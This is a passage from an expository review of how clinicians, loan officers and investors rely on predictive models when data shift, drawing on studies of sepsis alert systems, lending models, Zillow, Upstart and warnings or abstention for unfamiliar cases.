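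The company did not keep records of rejected applicants because the law protects their data. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not bias their comparison, since officers rarely rejected anyone the model had approved, so nearly all the missing applicants are ones both had rejected. That is reasonable for measuring what officers add to the model. But if both underrated some kind of business, researchers could not detect it from these records.

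People with private information do not always give it the right weight. The special issue's editors describe three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people tended to average their own prediction with an algorithm's using fixed weights, so they followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. For example, a loan officer who knows that the model already includes a borrower's debts can avoid counting them again.

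### A banker with the final say

Investors often receive a model's prediction through an adviser, whose involvement can change how much they trust it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at a large German savings bank. They trained a neural network to predict defaults, using about a million loans from a peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend to one another. Its predictions were 73% accurate. Twenty-seven bankers assessed loans before and after seeing the model's risk rating. Their final recommendations matched the model's 70% of the time and were about as accurate.

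The researchers then approached customers visiting two branches in October and November 2021 and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. At least a tenth of the customers would receive the real payoff from one of their decisions. Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI system, and others learned that it came from a banker working with AI. A third group received the banker's advice without learning that AI was involved.

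After adjusting for differences in the advice and between customers, Yang and colleagues found that customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker working with AI had the final say. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 for safer ones, and only the first was statistically significant. The two increases differ by about 12 points, with a standard error of roughly 9, so the evidence that risk itself makes a banker more persuasive is weak.

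Customers followed the banker's advice about equally often whether or not they knew that AI had contributed. This suggests that they did not follow it out of a belief that a person and a model make better predictions together. A further online experiment with 100 participants suggested that the main reason for following the advice was emotional trust in the adviser.

The customers benefited because the advice was mostly good, with seven of the ten recommendations correct. When someone making a yes-or-no decision switches to the adviser's answer, the switch corrects an error if the advice is right and creates one if it is wrong. If the extra 15.5 points of agreement fell equally on good and bad advice, the share of correct decisions would change by

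15.5 × (2q − 1) percentage points

where q is the accuracy of the advice. At 70% accuracy, customers gain about 6 points. At 40%, they lose about 3.

Much of this additional trust looks unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it came from the banker's presence rather than from better predictions. It might not fall if the predictions got worse. Yang and colleagues warn that customers could rely too much on such advice where a model is unreliable. Their experiment could not test this, because the loans came from the same historical data as the training set and had already run their course, so economic conditions could not change the outcomes during the study. The experiment shows how a banker's involvement affects customers' reliance, but not how customers or bankers respond to shift.

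People can trust a human adviser less than an algorithm. The special issue's editors also describe a financial market experiment by Kormylo and colleagues in which people rejected advice from human experts when there was a risk of betrayal, and earned 20% less as a result. They did not reject an algorithm's advice in the same way. Investors may therefore find a banker reassuring but avoid one whose interests might differ from their own.

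### An adviser that fails once

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) used a business game to test what happens when good advice suddenly fails. The 449 online participants ran a lemonade stand for 14 simulated days, using the price of lemons and a weather forecast to decide how many cups to make. From day 3, they could switch to an adviser's recommendation after making their own choice. The adviser predicted demand perfectly until day 7, when it recommended making ten cups and nobody bought any.

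On day 3, 60% of participants followed the advice. After several days of perfect advice, the share had risen to 85.5% by day 7, but it fell to 61% the day after the adviser made one large error. The adviser was accurate again from then on, yet only 66% followed it on day 10.

The ideal observer from the earlier example would react less. Four perfect days would raise its estimate from 75% to 88%, and the failure would lower it only to 78%. But the observer counts only right and wrong answers, whereas participants also lost money in proportion to the size of the error.

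Explanations reduced the reaction. Use of the algorithm fell by 41% after the failure among people who saw its recommendation without an explanation. It fell by 16% among those who were told which data the algorithm used, including their own previous sales, and by 21% among those who read that it was 90% certain. Both differences only just reached statistical significance. The advice was identical in every group, so the explanations made people more tolerant of an error without helping them distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. That tolerance helped in this game but could be harmful if a model had stopped working.

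Because the rules linking weather to demand never changed and the adviser failed on only one day, the game shows how people react to a single dramatic error, not to distribution shift. Participants also saw the results at once, which real investors seldom do. Relying less on the adviser after one bad day was a mistake here, but it would have been right if the failure had been the start of a lasting decline. Participants could not tell from a single error whether such a decline had begun.

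### Predicted profits as explanations

A lending model can also display the predicted profit or loss from each option. Jakubik and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with 121 people, who did not need lending experience. Each participant judged 12 loan applications from a peer-to-peer platform. The model's recommendation was correct for eight and wrong for four.

People followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation and 62.5% when they saw which features mattered most to the model. When they saw the predicted profit or loss from lending and from not lending, they followed 70.9%. The study was too small to tell whether this increase was due to chance (p = 0.14). Most of the increase came from recommendations not to lend that displayed a predicted loss. If the effect is real, it could worsen undue caution after a shift, because a lender who follows such a recommendation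 never finds out whether the loss would have happened.

Average accuracy was about 66% in all three groups. Always following the model would have been right 66.7% of the time, so participants' judgment did not improve on the model overall. The "correct" decisions were partly estimates, because the data do not record what would have happened under the option not taken. The loans dated from 2007 to 2018. Because conditions did not change during the task and participants had no private information about the borrowers, the pilot tests only how the presentation of a prediction affects reliance.

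### Applications written with language models

Some newer work examines a change in the inputs. Lenders may treat a well-written application as a sign of a careful borrower, but that sign loses its value when anyone can have a language model write the application. This has the form of concept shift, because the same quality of writing no longer indicates the same chance of repayment.

*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* uses AI models of lenders' decisions to estimate how borrowers' use of ChatGPT affects lending. If lenders kept their old habits, the false positive rate, which is the share of bad borrowers who get loans, would rise by 8.31 percentage points, more than doubling. The damage is smaller when lenders adapt. These are calculations of how lenders might behave, not observations of loan officers noticing the change.

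Lu's research page describes a more direct test by Lu, Dhillon and colleagues, in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applications written with a language model from none to 75%. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators made better decisions about qualified borrowers, and default rates did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications became too alike to be informative. Evaluators then put in less effort and were more reluctant to approve loans, and the loans they approved performed worse.

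The evaluators therefore responded to the shift, but their response made their decisions worse. Because they were judging applications themselves rather than deciding whether to follow a model, this is only indirect evidence of what loan officers would do if a model's predictions became less reliable.

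## What deployed systems in hospitals and finance have shown

Hospitals, lenders and property companies have used some models for years, and their records cover far more decisions than any experiment on trust. The records also include real distribution shifts, such as a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. But several things tend to change at once in a hospital or market, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell why a model failed or why people changed how they used it.

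### A sepsis model that learned from clinicians' suspicions

Many American hospitals keep patient records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and each chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

To train its sepsis prediction model, Epic needed to know which past patients had sepsis and when it began. According to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model at the University of Michigan, objected that it had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at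 the time they recognised it. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the training data would probably have recorded that patient as not having it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, which had not supplied any of the training data. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from more than 900,000 patients and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

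The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's reflects more than distribution shift. The Michigan researchers tested the model on new patients, but they also defined sepsis differently and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model may have predicted sepsis as Epic defined it about as well as Epic reported and still have been poor at the task nurses and doctors needed help with, much like the pneumonia network.

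### Alerts that agree with what the doctor already thinks

An alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore scored the model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations in three ways. They first counted every prediction up to discharge, then only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and then only those made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a sign of poor blood flow).

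| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All, up to discharge** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| **Before sepsis criteria were met** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| **Before any sign of treatment** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the criteria were met in 85% of sepsis cases, so most patients would have needed the warning in the situation this row covers.

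Part of the drop occurs because less information is available early in a hospital stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of the Epic model, whose inputs included antibiotics, fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model relied partly on clinicians' orders.

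Users can't easily see this kind of error. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order raises the score, and an alert appears that seems to confirm the suspicion. Lu and Yin found that people without feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure, and by that measure the Epic model would look good. A doctor who treated the alert as new evidence would be counting their own suspicion twice. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which septic patients did not get antibiotics any sooner when the model was used, as one would expect if the alerts mostly repeated what staff already knew.

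### Epic's reply and the cost of an alert

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ward staff, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before deployment. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

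The threshold could explain many of the false alarms but not the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Raising it would also have made the model miss even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds it already missed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, so tuning could not have fixed how it ranked patients either.

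The argument about the 183 patients is better, because the model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. But it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, or about 38 for each of these patients. Whether the alerts are worth checking depends on how long each check takes and on what the hospital would otherwise use. In the Healthcare IT News article *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than a common checklist of sepsis signs.

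Staff did not always ignore the false alarms. Anand Habib, a physician quoted in MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, described a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. Sepsis warnings came up two or three times a day, and Habib thought they distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

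### Alerts during COVID-19

The pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared a sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

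Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains some of the increase. If none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. Even then, the rise from 14% to 21% would require additional alerts among the patients still in hospital, many of whom had a new disease that also causes fever and fast breathing.

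At the University of Michigan, nurses reported that the sepsis model was alerting too often, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. This is one of the clearest recorded cases of staff noticing a change and an organisation acting on it. Nurses could notice quickly because they can see the number of alerts during a shift, without learning which patients turned out to have sepsis. If the model had instead begun to miss more cases and alert less often, the ward would have become quieter and nurses would have had less to complain about.

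The nurses were right that the burden had grown, but nobody knows whether the model had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward. A correct alert for a COVID-19 patient might also have prompted the wrong treatment, they add, because hospitals designed their responses for bacterial sepsis. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call for hospitals to set up protocols for monitoring and updating models. Hospitals would then depend less on complaints from the ward.

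### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, each hospital can train it on its own past patients, and it predicts sepsis as defined by international consensus rather than by billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, while the old version kept scoring the same patients silently.

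| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **AUC across the four systems** | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| **Alerted patients who had sepsis, when alerts catch 60% of cases** | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better everywhere. It also performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. The comparison slightly favours the new version because the researchers judged both versions by the definition that only the new one was trained to predict.

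Most alerts were still false. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, this limitation excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis.

Performance varied widely between hospitals. The score cutoff that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a nurse who had learned what a score of 20 means at one would misread it at the other. Both versions did worse at hospitals with more complex patients. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUC, so the type of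 patient probably matters more.

By August 2025, four years after the critical findings, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. These figures do not measure how much their staff relied on the first version.

### TREWS, a sepsis system that waits for symptoms

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), all of whom had used TREWS for at least several months at a 285-bed hospital. None fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly believed it checked each measurement against a fixed limit. They did not think knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

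The clinicians trusted the system for other reasons. They had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, a colleague or head of department had recommended it, or they had read about its validation. They could also question the developers and have the alerts adjusted. One emergency doctor wanted to see the population used for validation and judge "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". This is a sensible check for distribution shift, but it covers only the differences a doctor can think to look for.

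Clinicians also valued being able to check an alert by examining the patient. At their request, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Having a sign to check gives some protection if the model starts to flag the wrong patients, because a doctor at the bedside may see that the alert is mistaken. It doesn't help patients the model fails to flag, and waiting for the sign gives up some of the early warning the model is meant to provide. Clinicians said that before acting on a warning about a patient without symptoms, they would need evidence from a trial or the experience of dismissing an alert that later proved right.

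Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of the 31,591 alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, whereas users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45%. But they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. A researcher who counted responses as reliance would therefore overestimate how often clinicians agreed with TREWS.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to a TREWS alert within three hours. Response times were not randomized, however. Clinicians may respond faster when the ward is quiet or the diagnosis is obvious, and either could improve survival without any help from the model.

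The evidence for TREWS comes largely from people with ties to it. The interview study has an author affiliated with Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the company's sepsis device, which Medical Device Network describes as part of the TREWS platform. In a validation study at four hospitals, physicians reviewed the records afterwards to decide which patients had had sepsis. The device flagged 79.4% of those patients around the time of onset. It missed its preset target, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80%, but the FDA cleared it on the evidence as a whole. Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct, compared with the 38% that clinicians had confirmed in use. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the validation study counted a flag more than a day from onset as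 false. Seeing an alert could also make clinicians readier to diagnose sepsis, which would raise the share of alerts they confirm.

### Dim rooms in Thai clinics

The inputs to Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease changed when it was deployed in Thailand. Nurses there photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, who may then wait weeks for a specialist to grade the pictures. The system could grade them in minutes. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

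The developers had set a high standard for image quality, and few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken properly. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses put through it in the first six months. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the photograph showed a healthy eye. This frustrated nurses, some of whom discouraged patients from taking part because of the extra travel.

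The system responded cautiously to covariate shift by refusing to grade photographs too unlike those it could read. These refusals prevented some wrong grades but burdened patients and staff, who judged the system by that burden. In a later study of 7,651 patients in Thai primary care, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system was 94.7% accurate. The trouble in the first clinics therefore seems to have come more from the setting and the referral rule than from wrong grades.

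### Risk estimates that drift while the ranking holds

Some models fail in a way that staff would not notice and the usual accuracy score would not show. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Davis and colleagues that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models used methods from logistic regression to neural networks. The researchers trained them on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012.

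All of the kidney injury models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, with an AUC of roughly 0.75, but their calibration got worse because they increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Meanwhile, patients became older, more of them had diabetes or cancer, and doctors prescribed different drugs. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, attribute the drift to both label shift and concept shift.

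A doctor would have had little chance of noticing the error. The patients with the highest scores were still the most likely to be injured, so comparisons between patients on the ward would have looked right. Only the overall level of predicted risk was wrong, and that is hard to judge from individual cases. Suppose a model predicts a 12% risk for a group of patients whose true risk is 10%. Among 100 such patients, the doctor would expect 12 injuries and see about 10, but chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 3. The doctor would need a careful record of every outcome for around 900 patients before the gap was twice as large as the typical variation from chance.

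The error still matters if a hospital acts on the estimated risk. If the hospital withholds a drug whenever the estimate exceeds 10%, it will withhold the drug from patients who could safely take it but whose risk was overestimated. These patients will then do well, which makes the policy look successful.

Van Calster and colleagues also describe a much larger drift in EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, its average estimate rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% by 2011, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. An experienced surgeon might well have noticed that far fewer patients were dying than predicted, but might also have attributed the difference to skill.

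### Zillow's home-buying programme

In finance, a company's accounts reflect both its models' errors and its managers' decisions. From 2018 Zillow, an American property website, bought houses directly from their owners, made small repairs and resold them. Its models estimated what each house would sell for several months later. In November 2021 Zillow announced it would close the programme.

In its results for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated. Prices had risen very fast after the first months of the pandemic and were now rising more slowly, so recent sales were a poor guide to prices over the next few months.

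Managers had also chosen to expand quickly. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in that quarter and sold 3,032, which made any given error much more expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that managers who feared falling behind competitors had pushed that year to buy more houses, partly by raising offers. If so, Zillow overpaid partly because managers chose to go above the model's price. Zillow's rival Opendoor bought houses in the same market and did not take a comparable loss that year, so the change in prices can't be the whole explanation.

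A third cause involves both the model and the management. When a company makes offers based on a model's valuations, the owners' choices determine which of the model's errors affect the company. Suppose it values 100 similar houses correctly on average, but its offers are $20,000 too high for half of them and $20,000 too low for the rest. Owners who know what their house is worth accept only the high offers, so the company buys 50 houses and overpays by $20,000 for each. A test on past sales would not reveal this, because it includes houses whose owners would have refused the offer.

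Zillow's shares lost about a quarter of their value the day after the announcement. The company cut about a quarter of its staff. Neither reaction measures trust in the model alone, since investors had also just learned of a large loss and the end of a business they had expected to grow.

### Upstart when interest rates rose

Upstart, an American company, uses a machine learning model to approve and price personal loans. Banks and investors provide most of the money, so they bear most of the loss if the model underestimates the risk of default. The company grew quickly in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero and government payments during the pandemic had helped borrowers keep up with their debts. Then the payments ended, prices rose, and from March 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly.

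For many of the loans made in 2021, more borrowers defaulted than the model had predicted, which fits the pattern of concept shift. Upstart said the model still separated safe borrowers from risky ones better than ordinary credit scores did. If so, the problem resembled the one in the kidney models, because the model still ranked borrowers well but its estimates of risk had become too low. However, Upstart had a strong interest in making that claim. In 2023 it began to publish an index of how far the economy was raising losses above their usual level. An index of 1.5, for example, means that lenders should expect 50% more defaults than in normal conditions.

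Lenders and investors withdrew much sooner than that. In May 2022 Upstart lowered its revenue forecast and disclosed that the loans on its own books had more than doubled in three months. Its shares lost more than half their value in a day. In July the company said it was short of funding because lenders and investors were worried about the economy. Its revenue fell from $842 million in 2022 to $514 million in 2023.

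Investors had a good reason to leave even if they believed every estimate the model made, so their leaving does not by itself show a collapse of trust in it. If a set of loans should return 8% and government bonds pay 1%, the investor earns 7 percentage points for taking the risk. If the bonds then pay 5%, that reward falls to 3 points with no change in the model. Rising defaults gave investors a second reason to leave, and public data do not separate the effects of the two. Unlike the nurses at Michigan, who could only complain and wait for the hospital to act, investors could stop relying on the model at once by declining to buy the next loan.

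### What banks reported

Surveys cover more ordinary cases than the public failures at Zillow and Upstart. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (2020), the Bank of England reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of machine learning models at about 35% of the banks it surveyed. Unemployment and payment holidays had moved outside their usual range, and banks also had to recalibrate older kinds of model.

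The other banks' models may have kept working well, or the banks may not have known that they had a problem. Payment holidays let borrowers stop paying without defaulting, so for some months a bad credit model's errors would not have shown up as defaults. The banks were also reporting on themselves to their own regulator.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used some form of AI and that 46% only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. A bank that does not fully understand a supplier's model will find it harder to judge whether a change in the economy has put the model out of date.

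### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians' opinions about AI do not closely match their use of it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how a system produces its outputs increases their trust, and 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

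The first answer fits poorly with what users of working systems report. The clinicians who used TREWS did not understand it and did not feel they needed to. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 19 people, nearly all of them professionals in cancer care. The participants did not see a lack of explanations as a serious obstacle when the tool read images, because they could look at the image themselves. They accepted a tool more once it had become part of their routine, but they also described relying on it too much and reviewing its results less critically.

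People may therefore ask for explanations when they consider a system in the abstract, but come to trust it through use. That trust would be a problem after a shift, because a good record, a colleague's recommendation and a familiar routine all rest on how the system performed before the change. If clinicians also check its results less, they are less likely to notice that it has become worse.

Trust also depended on how sick the patient was. In the survey by Darla and colleagues, 75% of respondents would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, 47% for one who was deteriorating and 44% for a critically ill one. Trusting AI less for sicker patients is reasonable if mistakes do more harm to them or if the models predict less accurately for them. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice, though 17 of those 22 were at least moderately confident in its recommendations. Experience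 may have raised their confidence, or confident people may have been more willing to start using AI. The survey used mock alerts and hypothetical cases, so it does not show whether the clinicians who expressed doubts would override a real recommendation.

### What the rules require after deployment

Regulators increasingly expect someone to monitor a model once it is in use, but the duties differ by sector. American makers of medical devices must report harmful events and keep a quality system, and some devices carry further conditions. The FDA's clearance of the Bayesian Health device describes a plan to track its accuracy, investigate any decline and inform users. Many hospital prediction models have never gone through FDA review. Since 2011, guidance from American bank supervisors has expected banks to monitor their models and compare predictions with outcomes. British supervisors have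 expected similar things of larger banks since May 2024. In the European Union, medical device law already requires makers to follow their products after sale. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for providers and users of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for credit scoring and August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Such rules mostly concern the model's accuracy, so a hospital could satisfy them without measuring whether its doctors accept wrong predictions.

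### Why records rarely isolate shift

To show that distribution shift made a model worse, a researcher has to hold everything else constant, including the model, the definition of the outcome and the way people use the predictions. This is seldom possible with deployed systems. During the pandemic, Michigan's patients changed, but so did staffing, treatment and the number of people in the hospital. When Zillow's forecasts failed, its managers were also buying homes faster.

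Using a model can change the data that researchers judge it by. The study of Epic's second version used a definition of sepsis that requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the records count the patient as a case of sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because alerts could change which patients receive the diagnosis without changing the total. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

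The kidney-injury study comes closest to isolating the effect of shift. Its researchers kept the models fixed and applied them to similar records from each later year in the same hospital system. This was possible because no doctor was acting on the predictions, which also means the study contains no evidence about trust. At Michigan, nurses responded to a model in changed conditions, but no one measured whether it had become less accurate.

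## Tests of warnings, abstention and user training

Michigan's nurses noticed a change because they saw more alerts. Many shifts in the data give users no such visible sign, so researchers have tested warnings that a case looks unlike the training data, and built models that decline to predict for such cases. Others have tried to teach users in advance where a model fails.

### Warnings and endorsements

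People who adjust a model's predictions should usually adjust them more when the model is extrapolating, but in *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues expected people to make much the same adjustment every time. Suppose a model's forecasts are right for typical cases but 20 units too low for unusual ones. Someone who always adds 10 will be off by 10 units in both kinds of case.

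Their first online experiment supported this. People who worked on a mix of typical and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind. The main difficulty therefore seems to have been knowing when to make a large adjustment and when to make a small one.

In a second experiment, some participants saw a warning when a case had unusual feature values. The warning reduced their average distance from the best prediction by 35%. An endorsement, which marked typical cases, reduced it by 28%, and both messages together reduced it by 49%. If these percentages applied to the first experiment, people who saw both messages would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case.

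In a third experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues used cases with values just outside the training range, which they call "fringeliers". These are a hard test for a warning because a model trained on borrowers aged up to 70 may work almost as well at 71, so a user who reacts strongly to the warning could overcorrect. They found that the warnings and endorsements still worked.

A warning is only as good as its test for unusual cases. In the pneumonia data, a simple range check would pass a pulse of 80 because it lies between the lowest and highest recorded values, even though the model had no data near it. If a new drug changes patients' outcomes but not their measurements, the system will also keep endorsing the model's predictions for typical patients after those predictions have become wrong.

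### What doctors wanted from alerts

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists and four other physicians to look for pneumonia in 26 chest X-rays. A mock diagnostic tool showed them a real model's predictions, sometimes with an alert. The alerts marked very high or very low confidence, an X-ray unlike the training data (apparently a child's), or a heatmap that highlighted an area outside the lungs.

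Seven of the eight doctors wanted the high-confidence alert. They used it mostly when they disagreed with the model, as a reason to think again, get another opinion or look at the patient's history. Two worried that it would push them towards the model's answer. All four non-radiologists wanted the low-confidence alert, but the radiologists were divided.

All four non-radiologists liked the alert for unfamiliar X-rays, but only one radiologist did. Four doctors said it led them to disregard the prediction. Another found it "more of a nuisance than anything", and one had to read it several times to understand it. The heatmap alert was the least popular, partly because doctors could often see that the heatmap was wrong. Most doctors did not find the longer alerts more helpful. Of the six doctors asked whether they wanted a prediction at all when it was less reliable, two said no.

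The researchers then tested the two confidence alerts with 33 radiologists. Each radiologist judged nine X-rays with alerts and nine without, first alone and then with the model's prediction. The alerts had no significant effect on accuracy, whether the model was right or wrong, and the radiologists did not clearly prefer the version with alerts.

This null result is not strong evidence against warnings about unfamiliar patients, because the second study included no such warnings. Its alerts also added little information, since they only labeled as high or low the confidence levels that radiologists could already see on the screen (96% or 99%, and 51% or 56%). The X-rays were also easy, and participants were right about seven of the eight relevant ones before they saw the prediction. A warning about an unfamiliar patient could be more useful, because a doctor who can see that an X-ray is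 a child's may not know that the model was trained only on adults.

### A sepsis model that can decline to predict

Instead of warning the user, a model can withhold its prediction. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, does this for patients who look unfamiliar. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. In outline, it works as follows:

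1. The model takes in a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and history, allows for the age of each measurement, and condenses them into a shorter list of numbers.
2. It compares this list with those of stored reference patients, some with sepsis and some without, and scores how unusual the new patient is.
3. A *conformal test* converts the score into a probability, using the share of reference patients who are at least as unusual.
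4. If the patient is too unlike the reference patients, the model labels the case "indeterminate". Otherwise it gives a sepsis risk.

In its standard form, the conformal test calculates

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of reference patients and k is how many of them are at least as unusual as the new one. Suppose there are 999 reference patients and 19 are at least as unusual. Then p is 2%, and a model with a cutoff of 5% would decline to predict. If a new patient really comes from the same population as the reference patients, this happens at most 5% of the time. The hospital can therefore limit how often the model refuses familiar patients. The test gives no matching guarantee about how many unfamiliar patients it will catch.

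Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on data from intensive care units and emergency departments in two American health systems. Across more than 6 million predictions, the model withheld about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. If 50 of every 1,000 predictions were for patients with sepsis, the model would withhold 194, of which 4 would be for patients with sepsis and 190 for patients without it, for whom any alarm would be false.

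For those 4, however, clinicians would have no estimate. The harm may be small if the model gives a prediction an hour later, once another test result has arrived. It would be larger if refusals were mostly in one group, such as patients with a rare chronic disease, who might never get a prediction. An average of 8% could hide this. Refusals can also burden patients and staff, as they did in the Thai eye clinics.

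Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared deaths before and after two emergency departments began using COMPOSER. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, hospital mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points. Other changes over the period may have contributed. The study also did not compare COMPOSER with a version that always gives a prediction, so its results don't establish how much abstaining helped.

### When the unfamiliar case should stay with the model

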